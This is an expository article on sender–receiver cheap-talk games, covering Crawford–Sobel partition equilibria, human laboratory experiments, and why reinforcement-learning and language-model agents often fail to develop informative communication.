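# How reinforcement-learning and language-model agents behave in sender–receiver games

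## The sender–receiver game and what theory predicts

A sender–receiver game is a model of advice. One player, the sender, knows something relevant to a decision. The other, the receiver, makes the decision after reading a message from the sender, and the result affects them both. Economists use the model to study expert advice, advertising and the work of legislative committees. More recently, researchers have used reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards, and large language models as the players. The theory predicts a limit on how much a message can reveal when the two players want different things, and experiments with people show how far human players depart from that prediction.

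Suppose a buyer hires an agent to advise on a bid for a house. The agent knows the right bid from studying the survey and recent sales. The buyer knows only that it lies between $400,000 and $500,000, with every figure equally likely. The buyer wants to bid exactly the right amount, but the agent, who earns a percentage of the price, wants a bid $4,000 higher. The right bid is the *state*, the agent's advice is the *message*, the buyer's bid is the *action*, and the $4,000 gap between the bids they want is the *bias*. Their interests partly align, because both want a higher bid on a better house and a wildly inflated bid would lose the agent a client.

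The agent's advice is *cheap talk* because it does not itself reduce the agent's payoff, does not bind anyone, and cannot be checked before the buyer bids. The agent also cannot commit to a reporting rule before learning the state. If it could, the game would be Bayesian persuasion.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), and economists usually call it the Crawford–Sobel model. In its most common version, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a message to the receiver, who then chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − ω)², so its ideal action is ω. The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so its ideal action is ω + b, where b is the bias. Only the sender knows ω, but both players know everything else. In the house example, 0 stands for $400,000, 1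 stands for $500,000, and b is 0.04.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. When b is zero, it is an equilibrium for the sender to state ω and the receiver to believe it. When b is positive, no equilibrium lets the receiver work out the state exactly from every message. If one did, the receiver would always choose a = ω, and a sender in state ω would lose b² by sending the message for that state. The sender could instead send the message for state ω + b, get the action ω + b, and lose nothing. The sender would therefore deviate, and the receiver would infer the wrong state.

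The result is the same if the code is not literal. If the agent always names the right bid plus $4,000 and the buyer subtracts $4,000, the buyer still learns the state, and the agent still gains by adding another $4,000.

The sender can still communicate in equilibrium, but less precisely. Suppose the sender can induce two actions, a and a′, in an equilibrium, with a the lower. The sender is indifferent between them at the one state ω where its ideal action, ω + b, is halfway between them. Above that state the sender prefers a′, and below it a. The receiver therefore chooses a only after messages sent in states at or below ω, and since a is the average of those states, a cannot exceed ω. The halfway point, ω + b, is then at least b above a, so a′ is at least 2b above a. Only finitely many actions that far apart fit in the interval from 0 to 1. Sobel sets out the general form of this argument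 in *Cheap Talk* (2007), a set of lecture slides.

The result is a *partition equilibrium*. The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. The receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval, which is the average state within it. (The original existence proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired; the theorem itself stands.)

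The sender's indifference at each boundary fixes where the boundaries go. Write t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1 for the ends of the N intervals. At the boundary tᵢ, the action just below is (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 and the action just above is (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2. A sender at tᵢ must find them equally good, so tᵢ + b must lie halfway between them:

tᵢ + b = (tᵢ₋₁ + 2tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/4

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

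tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it. Advice is therefore most precise at the low end, where a sender who wants high actions has least reason to claim to be, and it gets vaguer going up. The N lengths must add up to 1, which fixes the first one, ℓ₁:

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N

An equilibrium with N intervals exists only if ℓ₁ is positive, that is, if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest N that meets this condition is

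N(b) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The maximum is 7 intervals at b = 0.01, 4 at b = 0.04, 3 at b = 0.08 and 2 at b = 0.12. From b = 0.25 upwards only one interval fits, and one interval carries no information at all. In the house example, an agent who wants a bid $25,000 too high, on a range of $100,000, can tell the buyer nothing believable.

The players also need some common interests that vary with the state. If agents wanted the highest possible bid whatever the house was worth, they would all send whichever message produced it, and the buyer would learn nothing. Sobel notes that this rules out informative cheap talk by job applicants who all want the highest wage, or by sellers who all want buyers to think their goods are excellent.

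### A worked case: b = 0.04

With b = 0.04, each interval is 0.16 longer than the last. At most four intervals fit, since 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96, which is under 1. The first interval has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and the others have lengths 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries fall at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51.

In the house example, the agent in effect tells the buyer that the right bid is below $401,000, between $401,000 and $418,000, between $418,000 and $451,000, or above $451,000. The buyer responds by bidding $400,500, $409,500, $434,500 or $475,500, respectively. We can check the boundary at $418,000. An agent who knows that the right bid is exactly $418,000 would like the buyer to bid $422,000, which is $12,500 away from each of the two nearest bids on offer, $409,500 and $434,500.

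When the state falls in an interval of length ℓ, which happens with probability ℓ, the receiver's average squared error is ℓ²/12. The receiver's expected loss is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals, or about 0.0132. With no information, the receiver would always choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833. Under full revelation, the loss would be 0.

The sender's expected loss is b² = 0.0016 higher than the receiver's in each case. The receiver's errors average out to zero, so the action falls short of the sender's ideal by b on average, which adds b² to the sender's loss. The sender would also lose least under full revelation, 0.0016 against 0.0148 in the four-interval equilibrium. Full revelation cannot last, because the sender would gain by exaggerating if the receiver believed the messages.

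Four intervals is only the maximum. At the same bias there are equilibria with three, two and one:

| Intervals | Boundaries | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0833 | 0.0849 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.0224 | 0.0240 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 0.0135 | 0.0151 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first split. Adding the fourth interval, which covers only the lowest hundredth of the range, reduces the receiver's loss by about 2%.

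### Babbling and the choice among equilibria

The equilibrium with one interval is called *babbling*. The sender's messages are independent of the state, and the receiver ignores them. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the messages give the receiver no information to act on, and the receiver would ignore an informative message anyway. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, even when the players' interests coincide completely.

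The theory therefore limits how much information the sender can convey, but it doesn't predict which of the equilibria up to that limit the players will reach. Even within one equilibrium the words are arbitrary, so "low" could mean the top interval if both players understood it that way.

Researchers who want one prediction usually take the equilibrium with the most intervals, commonly arguing that both players prefer it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that, with squared losses, each player's expected payoff depends only on how much uncertainty about the state remains after the message, except that the sender also loses a constant b². Both players therefore rank the equilibria in the same order, whatever the size of the bias.

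That agreement holds only before the sender learns the state, a qualification Crawford and Sobel include in their result. At b = 0.04, a sender who learns that ω is 0.46 wants the action 0.5, which is the action under babbling. In the four-interval equilibrium the action would be 0.345, so this sender would prefer babbling despite any appeal to joint benefit.

A second argument concerns the sender in the lowest state. In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008) propose a test called "no incentive to separate", or NITS. An equilibrium passes if this sender does at least as well in it as by revealing the state and being believed. At b = 0.04, the sender wants the action 0.04. Revealing ω = 0 would produce the action 0 and a loss of 0.0016. The four-interval equilibrium passes because it gives this sender the action 0.005 and a loss of about 0.0012. The three-interval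 equilibrium fails because it gives the action 0.087 and a loss of about 0.0022, and those with fewer intervals fail by more. Under a regularity condition that the uniform case meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect play to pass the test. For example, equilibria that fail it drop out if a few senders always tell the truth and a few receivers always believe what they are told, or if there is a small penalty for lying. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, give a reason based on learning. They restrict players to strategies in which higher states go with higher messages and higher messages with higher actions, and prove that if players keep switching to the best reply to each other's latest strategy, play converges to the equilibrium that passes the test.

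These arguments are reasonable, but each one assumes something about the players. The learning result, for instance, starts with players who already treat a higher message as meaning a higher state, so it does not cover agents that begin with no shared language. Stricter tests do not necessarily help. One well-known refinement rules out an equilibrium if some group of senders could invent a new message that the receiver would have reason to believe, but Sobel points out that this typically eliminates every equilibrium.

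### Measuring how much gets through

Researchers compare actual play with the theory by measuring how much information a message carries. They use two kinds of measure, which can give different results.

*Normalised mutual information* is the share of the uncertainty about the state that the message removes:

(H(ω) − H(ω | m)) / H(ω)

Here H(ω) is the entropy of the state, a standard measure of uncertainty, and H(ω | m) is the average entropy left after the receiver sees the message m. The value is 0 under babbling and 1 under full revelation. Condorelli and Furlan (2023) use this value in *Cheap Talking Algorithms* to score reinforcement learners that play a version of the game with six possible states.

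*Payoff-based informativeness* measures how well the receiver could do with the messages. In the model with squared losses, a receiver who responds to each message with the average state given that message has an expected loss equal to the variance in the state that remains after the message, so messages are more useful when they leave less variance.

Suppose the state is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. One sender reports only whether the state is one of the three lowest values or one of the three highest. Another names the state if it is 0 or 0.2, and otherwise says only that it is one of the other four.

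| Sender's rule | Normalised mutual information | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half or upper half | 0.39 | 0.027 |
| Exact at 0 and 0.2, otherwise vague | 0.48 | 0.033 |
| Babbling | 0 | 0.117 |

The second sender reveals more when measured by mutual information, but the first reveals more when measured by payoff. Mutual information ignores how far apart two values are, so confusing 0.4 with 1 counts no more heavily than confusing 0.4 with 0.6. The receiver's loss depends only on that distance.

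The disagreement can be large in the Crawford–Sobel game itself. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, a benchmark of language models' honesty, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) compute a normalised mutual information of 0.327 for the best equilibrium at b = 0.04. On that measure, the sender withholds about two thirds of the information. Yet the same equilibrium cuts the receiver's loss by 84%, from 0.0833 to 0.0132.

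When the state can take any value between 0 and 1, it has no finite entropy to divide by, so researchers first sort the states into bins. Hasani Balyani and colleagues use 20 bins. With 100 bins, the same equilibrium would have a normalised mutual information of 0.23. A reported figure can therefore be interpreted only alongside the equilibrium value computed with the same bins, and comparing raw figures across studies is risky.

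Mutual information between state and message describes only the sender's behavior, while payoff also depends on how the receiver interprets the message. A receiver who misreads informative messages can still get a poor payoff, as happened in the best-known laboratory test.

### How people play the game

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, ran the game with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. (The figures here are from the working paper; the journal version appeared in 2006.) The state s was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal probability. The sender could name one of those numbers, or name several and let the computer pick one of them at random. The receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9 and earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points. The sender's ideal action was s + d. Players switched roles at random, and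 no pair met twice. The main sessions produced 1,110 rounds.

Cai and Wang chose four values of d, each with a different most informative equilibrium. At d = 0.5, the sender fully reveals the state. At d = 1.2, the sender separates {1, 3} from {5, 7, 9}. At d = 2, the sender separates 1 from {3, 5, 7, 9}, and at d = 4, babbling is the only equilibrium. They compared three correlations with their equilibrium values.

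| d | State and message: equilibrium / observed | Message and action: equilibrium / observed | State and action: equilibrium / observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 / 0.916 | 1.000 / 0.965 | 1.000 / 0.876 |
| 1.2 | 0.750 / 0.896 | 0.866 / 0.924 | 0.866 / 0.830 |
| 2 | 0.500 / 0.734 | 0.707 / 0.794 | 0.707 / 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.000 / 0.391 | 0.000 / 0.542 | 0.000 / 0.207 |

As predicted, every observed correlation falls as d rises. But senders revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows at every d above 0.5, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have, which is the *overcommunication* in the title.

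The June 2024 version of Condorelli and Furlan's paper cites this experiment as evidence of "slight under-communication" by human subjects, but a version from October 2024 says that people over-communicate. The earlier phrase was wrong as a description of the messages. It does have some basis in the last column of the table, where the correlation between state and action fell short of equilibrium at d = 1.2 and d = 2, so less of the information ended up in decisions. But the shortfall at d = 1.2 is not statistically significant, and the one at d = 2 reversed in both sessions that Cai and Wang ran as robustness checks.

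At the middle values of d, the overcommunication is also smaller than it looks in the first column. To get the equilibrium figures of 0.750 and 0.500, Cai and Wang treat a vague message as a random pick from the states it covers, which weakens its correlation with the state. A receiver who understood the code would lose no information from this and could still choose actions that correlate with the state at 0.866 and 0.707. The observed 0.896 and 0.734 are only a little higher than those figures. Overcommunication is clearest at d = 4, where theory predicts that no information is conveyed but people still revealed a good deal.

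At a bias of d = 4, receivers averaged 65.84 points, less than the expected 71.59 they would have earned by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.89, more than the predicted 29.46. Senders named 9 in 332 of the 580 rounds. In those rounds the state averaged 5.96 and the receivers' action averaged 6.61, so receivers discounted the exaggeration, but not enough.

This persisted with experience. Cai and Wang found no trend towards equilibrium in a session where 32 people played 31 rounds at d = 4. It also didn't seem to come from deference to a better-informed expert, since the pattern was the same when senders had only a noisy signal of the state. Cai and Wang favour limited reasoning as the explanation. In their account, some senders tell the truth and some receivers believe them. Others think one step further. These senders name the action they want a believing receiver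 to take, and these receivers subtract d from the message. About three quarters of the subjects fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated one. When a truthful sender meets a receiver who subtracts 4, information is lost even though the message was clear, which helps explain how informative messages could lead to poor decisions. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects.

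The laboratory setup itself may produce the effect, because senders who must pick a number have no easy way to say "somewhere in the upper half", which is what a partition equilibrium requires. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) tested this with 74 subjects in Pittsburgh. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100. Some senders chose a number on a slider, and others typed whatever they liked into a text box. Each subject played 15 rounds with a bias of 80, where babbling is the only equilibrium, and then 15 with a bias of 40. On the unit scale a bias of 40 is b = 0.2, and the formula above gives a first interval of 0.1, so in the best equilibrium the receiver learns only whether the state is below −80.

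Free text moved play further from theory. The correlation between state and action was 0.47 with numbers and 0.64 with text, compared with about 0.37 if everyone had played the most informative equilibrium throughout. Only 4% of text messages named an interval, though senders could easily have done so. About 72% gave a precise figure, 13% were vague ("a medium positive number"), and 11% contained no relevant information. Text raised average earnings by about 50 cents, with most of the gain going to senders when the bias was high.

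The experiment is small, with three sessions for each type of message. The high bias always came first, so the better-informed actions under the lower bias may partly reflect practice. This problem does not affect the comparison between text and numbers.

This result is less clear evidence of why people overcommunicate. Minozzi and Woon argue that if the cause were a dislike of lying, the medium should not matter, and they take the difference between text and numbers as support for limits on strategic reasoning. But people may find it more uncomfortable to lie in their own words than to move a slider, in which case a dislike of lying would predict the same difference.

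## Why neural agents trained from scratch often leave the channel unused

Neural networks that start without a shared language often end up in the babbling equilibrium, where the symbols mean nothing. The game may have no informative equilibrium, training may fail to find one that exists, or one of the agents may have nothing to gain from communicating. The outcome looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ.

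### Learning a code from reward alone

In a typical experiment, the sender and the receiver are separate neural networks. The sender takes in the state and outputs a symbol from a fixed set, and the receiver takes in the symbol and outputs an action. The symbols have no meaning at first. After each round, a training algorithm adjusts each network so that choices followed by a high reward become more likely.

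Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish agents that are trained separately and exchange discrete symbols from those whose sender transmits continuous numbers. With a continuous channel, the algorithm can trace the receiver's errors back into the sender's network and correct the message directly. That makes learning easier but effectively turns the two agents into one large network. In the discrete setup, each agent learns only from its own reward and treats the other as part of its environment.

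Separate learning is hard to start, and a very small game shows why. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a state that is A or B with equal probability, a sender with two symbols, and a receiver that guesses the state. Both earn 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Without communication they earn 0.5 on average, and with a working code they earn 1. In general,

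expected reward = ½ + ½sr

Here s is how much more likely the sender is to use the first symbol in state A than in state B, and r is how much more likely the receiver is to guess A after the first symbol than after the second. Both run from −1 to 1. If the receiver ignores the symbols, r is 0, and nothing the sender does with them changes its reward. If the sender picks symbols at random, s is 0, and the receiver gains nothing by listening. (The reward is also 1 when s and r are both −1, which is the same code with the symbols swapped. Two pairs that train separately may therefore not understand each other.)

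In this game the deadlock is easily broken, because any accidental link between symbol and state gives the receiver a reason to listen, which gives the sender a reason to be clearer. But Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the deadlock can be stable when the receiver has a single best action without any message. Suppose state A has a probability of 80%. The receiver can earn 0.8 on average by always guessing A, and should guess B after a symbol only if that symbol is more than four times as likely in B as in A. A sender whose symbols are only slightly informative gets no response, so it has no reason to make them more informative. Training algorithms also often reward random behavior to encourage exploration, which pushes the sender back towards random symbols.

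### A negotiation game in which selfish agents stayed silent

*Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) reports an influential early failure. Two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own value for each type, from 0 to 10 per item, and cannot see the other's values. The agents take turns proposing divisions until one accepts the other's latest proposal. If they reach a randomly chosen limit of 4 to 10 turns without agreeing, both get nothing.

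Cao and colleagues compared two communication channels. On the proposal channel, each agent sees the other's proposals, which bind the proposer if the other accepts. On the symbol channel, the agents exchange short strings of arbitrary symbols, which are cheap talk. Proposals still determine the division, but the other agent can't see them, so it has to accept or refuse without knowing what was proposed, unless it can learn something from the symbols.

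Some agents were selfish and earned only the value of their own items. Others shared a reward equal to the sum of both agents' values. The table gives the joint reward as a fraction of the maximum, which the agents reach when each item goes to whoever values it more. Each figure is an average over 20 training runs.

| Reward | No channel | Symbols only | Proposals only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
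| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Shared | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents did no better with symbols than with no channel. The difference between 0.75 and 0.77 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.22 on each figure. Most of these agents' messages repeated a single symbol. Agents with a shared reward did use the symbols, but the gain was modest because they can already do well without talking if one agent takes everything it values.

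Cao and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recover the agents' hidden values from their messages. Chance accuracy was 20%. With selfish agents, the classifier was right 21% of the time for the agent that moved first and 25% for the agent that moved second. With a shared reward, the figures were 26% and 81%. The second mover had become the speaker and the first mover the listener, although the rules did not assign these roles.

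Cao and colleagues offered two explanations for why the selfish agents left the channel unused. The first was conflict of interest. They read Crawford and Sobel as showing that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount, though the theorem allows partial communication when the divergence is small. The second was that the agents had no memory of earlier games, so they could not punish a partner whose proposals did not match its messages.

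The shared-reward results may also reflect a problem with learning itself. With both channels open, the agents reached only 0.92, although they could have matched the 0.99 they reached with symbols alone by ignoring the proposals. Cao and colleagues suspect that training got stuck on the proposals, which had a meaning from the start.

### When training misses a better equilibrium

Eccles and colleagues studied games in which both agents share a reward, so conflicting interests cannot explain why the channel goes unused. In one game, a speaker and a listener each see a different handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, the listener names a number, and both earn 1 if that number is the sum of the two digits. The agents did not learn a useful code in any of 50 training runs. Their average reward stayed at 0.1, which the listener can earn by guessing the speaker's digit.

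Eccles and colleagues then added two terms to the training objective, one for the speaker and one for the listener, so that each agent would give the other something to learn from. The *signalling* term favors a speaker that uses a wide range of symbols overall but is fairly consistent in any one situation. The *listening* term favors a listener that acts differently with the message than it would without it. Neither term specifies what a symbol should mean, and most behavior that satisfies them earns no reward in the game.

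| Added term | Digit sum: runs with a useful code | Treasure Hunt: runs with a useful code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

In Treasure Hunt, one agent can find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but cannot reach it, and the other can reach it but has to search. Eccles and colleagues counted a run as useful if it scored higher than the best of 50 runs without communication. Even the runs that met this threshold often used crude codes, and the agent that could find the treasure typically reported on only one tunnel.

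The digit game also shows how the deadlock breaks. During training, Eccles and colleagues measured how much each agent could gain from the best possible use of the channel, given the other's current behavior. Without the added terms, both gains stayed low. With the listening term, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed, while the signalling term reversed that order.

Rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener also failed in all 50 runs. Garrido-Merchán explains that if the listener ignores every message, every message has zero influence, so the speaker still has no reason to prefer one to another. Eccles and colleagues add that a speaker can influence a listener with symbols unrelated to its digit.

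Newer algorithms do not necessarily solve the problem. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) tests five training methods on a standard cooperative task with one speaker and one listener. Each method had 25 runs of 750,000 steps, and the best of the 125 runs scored −21.6, short of the −10 required for success. Longer training might have helped, but the similar scores suggest that changing the method made little difference.

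Condorelli and Furlan's simpler learners, which store their estimates in tables, often do escape babbling. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) proves that welfare has a minimum level for one such sender when interests align.

### Symbols that carry information but change nothing

Researchers have to establish that a channel is unused before explaining why. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that informative symbols do not prove that agents are using the channel. They trained pairs of agents on simple games with partly conflicting payoffs that changed at random every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time.

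An agent's messages can appear to announce its next action even when they cannot affect the other agent. In games with two actions, Lowe and colleagues found that the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action was 0.202, where the maximum is about 0.69. It was almost the same, 0.198, when they replaced every message with a random one before delivery. It fell to 0.028 when they gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions.

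The pattern was therefore a by-product of the networks' design. A network that chooses actions learns to group situations by the action they call for. The message output used the same internal layers, so its messages followed the same grouping. Even an untrained message output produced a figure of 0.171.

Changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's action in 89% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. That agent had little reason to respond to messages, because it could already predict its partner's action from the payoffs.

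Positive normalised mutual information shows that one agent is signalling, but not that the other is listening. The direct test for listening is to change the message and see whether the receiver's action changes. Eccles and colleagues did this in Treasure Hunt by fixing the channel to a symbol that usually indicated a particular tunnel. In the typical run, the searching agent then reached that tunnel in an average of 36 steps, compared with 101 when they left the messages alone.

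### How much conflict communication can survive

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, built a game in which the conflict between selfish agents can be varied gradually, which Cao and colleagues could not do. The sender's target is a random point on a circle, and the receiver's target is b degrees further round. The sender sees its own target and sends one symbol. The receiver sees only the symbol and picks a point. Each agent's loss is the angle between that point and its own target. At b = 0° their interests coincide. At b = 180° the two losses always add up to 180°, so reducing one agent's loss increases the other's by the same amount.

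Without communication, each agent's loss averages 90°, so a combined loss below 180° is evidence that information got through. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested biases from 0° to 180° in steps of 30°. The combined loss rose with the bias. Information transfer was "chaotic and negligible" at 120°, and at 180° the agents settled into uninformative play.

Part of that rise would occur even with perfect communication, because the targets are b degrees apart and the combined loss cannot fall below b. This does not explain the result at 120°, where perfect communication could still have reduced the combined loss from 180° to 120°. The results also come from the best of 100 training configurations at each bias, so they show what agents can learn rather than what they usually learn.

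Noukhovitch and colleagues present the decline as matching Crawford and Sobel's theory, but they did not compute the equilibria of their own game, which uses a circle instead of a line. In the Crawford–Sobel model, each interval must be 4b longer than the one before it. The same condition applies at every boundary on the circle, so the intervals would have to keep growing all the way round and yet return to the length of the first, which is impossible for any b between 0° and 180°. As long as the receiver answers each symbol with a single point, as it did here, no equilibrium exists in which the symbols affect its choice.

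The agents were therefore not playing an equilibrium when information got through at 30°, 60° and 90°. This fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' observation that their agents generally did not settle on one policy. It also counts against Garrido-Merchán's claim that an informative code lasts through training only if it is an equilibrium. Agents can keep exchanging information while their code keeps changing, at least in training runs of this length.

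A low combined loss does not show that both agents benefit, either. Suppose b is 120° and the sender uses a fixed, precise code. The receiver can learn to hit its own target exactly, while the sender loses 120°. The combined loss is the lowest possible, but the sender would have lost only 90° if it had sent no useful information. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this *manipulation*, and use *communication* only when both agents do better than they would without it.

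They found manipulation when they replaced the symbols with a continuous number. When b was 120° or 150°, the receiver came close to its target and the sender usually lost about b. They recommend comparing runs by the sum of squared losses to avoid selecting manipulated ones. At b = 120°, losses of 0° and 120° have the same plain sum as 60° and 60°, but twice the sum of squares. The manipulation was partly technical in origin, since a small change in how the sender's network represented the randomness of its message made it much rarer. The result therefore does not show that continuous messages generally favor receivers.

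### When one side gains nothing

Noukhovitch and colleagues also reran the negotiation game with selfish agents. They consulted Cao and colleagues but could not fully reproduce the original results. In the original, agents with the symbol channel divided the items fairly evenly on average, though erratically. In the new runs, the first mover took most of the value whether or not the symbol channel was open.

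Noukhovitch and colleagues then made communication as easy as possible. Each agent only had to decide which parts of its actual proposal to show, rather than invent a code. The second mover showed much of its proposal, but the first mover hid everything, and the rewards stayed the same. The first mover was already winning, and it did worse when both agents could see the proposals. They conclude that the first mover had learned not to communicate.

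This is good evidence about the incentive to disclose, but it does not directly test cheap talk, because an agent in this version can hide its proposal but cannot misstate it. The diagnosis also fits the new runs better than the original ones, in which neither agent consistently dominated when the agents had symbols.

Noukhovitch and colleagues next changed the rules so that the game ends only when an agent repeats the other's latest proposal. Originally, an agent could accept a proposal with a separate signal, and the second mover quickly learned to accept anything. Under the new rules, both agents did equally badly without communication and earned more on average with the symbol channel, although their play was still somewhat chaotic and total rewards were low. The change made communication useful to both agents, but it altered more than the first mover's incentive, because agreement itself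 now depended on coordination.

Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each choose left or right, and only one knows which is correct. Each earns 1 for a correct choice and loses 0.1 for a wrong one. The informed agent can always choose correctly, so its reward does not depend on what it tells the other. When Yoshida and Taniguchi used reward to train the messages, the pair did no better than agents without a channel.

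Both babbling and telling the truth are equilibria here, because the informed agent loses nothing by being truthful. But it gains nothing either, so training does not push it towards the truth. When Yoshida and Taniguchi changed the rewards so that both agents earned 1 only if both chose correctly, the same kind of reward-trained messages worked.

Yoshida and Taniguchi also got around the problem by no longer using reward to train messages. Instead, each agent learns to send symbols that, combined with the other agent's, let it reconstruct its own observation. The symbols therefore carry information about what the agent sees, whether or not sending them earns a reward. This worked under both reward schemes. It also helped in a second game, where one agent knows the location of a prize on a grid but never earns a reward, and the other has to find it. Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2026),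 in *Dreamer-CPC*, improved on the result in the grid game by basing messages on what each agent has seen over time. But these methods work by training the sender to inform the receiver regardless of its own incentives. Yoshida and Taniguchi assume that the agents are not in direct competition, and a sender whose interests conflict with the receiver's could end up worse off by sharing what it sees.

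Agents that already have a language can also stop communicating. *s3* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train groups of language-model agents on tasks that require them to pool information. The agents stopped sharing information when each was rewarded only for its own answer, but learned to broadcast what they knew when the reward was shared. They could understand one another from the start, so the difficulty of inventing a code does not explain why they stopped sharing.

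### Telling the causes apart

A silent channel is not enough to identify its cause. Researchers have to change one part of the setup and see whether communication appears.

| Cause | What to change | What to keep fixed | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling is the only equilibrium | The degree of conflict | The training method | Circle game (Noukhovitch and colleagues) |
| Training misses a better equilibrium | The training method | The rewards | Digit sum (Eccles and colleagues) |
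| One side gains nothing | That agent's stake in the other's success | The state, actions and symbols | Left-or-right game (Yoshida and Taniguchi) |

The digit game shows a learning failure most clearly, because an informative equilibrium exists and both agents benefit from it. The left-or-right game clearly shows a missing incentive, because reward-trained messages worked once the informed agent had a stake in the other's choice. The circle game is a weaker test of whether babbling is the only equilibrium. By the argument above, babbling is already the only equilibrium at 30°, yet the agents still communicated some information there. The point at which communication fades therefore can't be where informative equilibria disappear. A better test would use the original Crawford–Sobel game, with biases on either side of 0.25.

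An informative equilibrium still exists when an agent is indifferent to informing the other, as in the left-or-right game. It may not exist when the agent would lose by informing the other, as the first mover would in the negotiation game. A small payment for accurate messages could be enough in the first case, but in the second the payment would have to cover the agent's loss.

Adding signalling and listening terms creates a similar complication, because the terms change what the agents are optimizing. If a code appears only while the terms are present, the agents may be using it to satisfy the terms rather than to do better in the game. Removing the terms once a code has formed and checking whether it lasts would settle this. Eccles and colleagues tested the terms only under a shared reward and left open whether they would help when agents' interests partly conflict. In that case, an agent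 that signals or listens more may be easier to exploit.

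## How much simple learning algorithms reveal when interests conflict

Condorelli and Furlan tested whether communication stops where informative equilibria disappear, which the circle game could not show. They used a small version of the Crawford–Sobel game, whose equilibria can be calculated and compared with what the learners do. Their learners mostly settled into an equilibrium, usually an informative one. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen paired a similar sender with a receiver that adjusts immediately. When the sender was biased, it never settled on a fixed code, yet both players did better than in any equilibrium.

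### How a table-based learner works

Both studies use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The learner uses a table rather than a neural network, and the table holds a running estimate of the reward for each choice in each situation. The sender's table has an entry for every pair of state and message, and the receiver's has one for every pair of message and action. Condorelli and Furlan's main game has six states (0, 0.2 and so on up to 1), six messages and eleven actions (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), so the sender's table has 36 entries and the receiver's has 66.

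After each round, the learner changes only the entry it has just used:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly new experience replaces old. Suppose b and α are both 0.1, the state is 0.4, the sender sends message 3, and the receiver chooses 0.6.

| Player | Entry | Old estimate | Reward | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
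| Sender | State 0.4, message 3 | −0.050 | −(0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1)² = −0.010 | −0.046 |
| Receiver | Message 3, action 0.6 | −0.030 | −(0.6 − 0.4)² = −0.040 | −0.031 |

The sender's payoff from the action was higher than its estimate, and the receiver's was lower than its own estimate. The next time the state is 0.4, the sender is slightly more likely to send message 3, and the receiver is slightly less likely to respond to message 3 with action 0.6.

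The learner chooses by a *softmax* rule, which makes the probability of each choice proportional to e^(estimate/τ). The higher the *temperature* τ, the more the learner experiments. If two messages have estimates 0.02 apart, a sender choosing between them picks the one with the higher estimate 55% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, 88% of the time at 0.01, and practically always at 0.001. Condorelli and Furlan start at 0.1 and lower the temperature by a fixed percentage every round, so the learner gradually stops experimenting. At 0.0005% a round, one of three rates they tried, the temperature falls tenfold about every 460,000 rounds.

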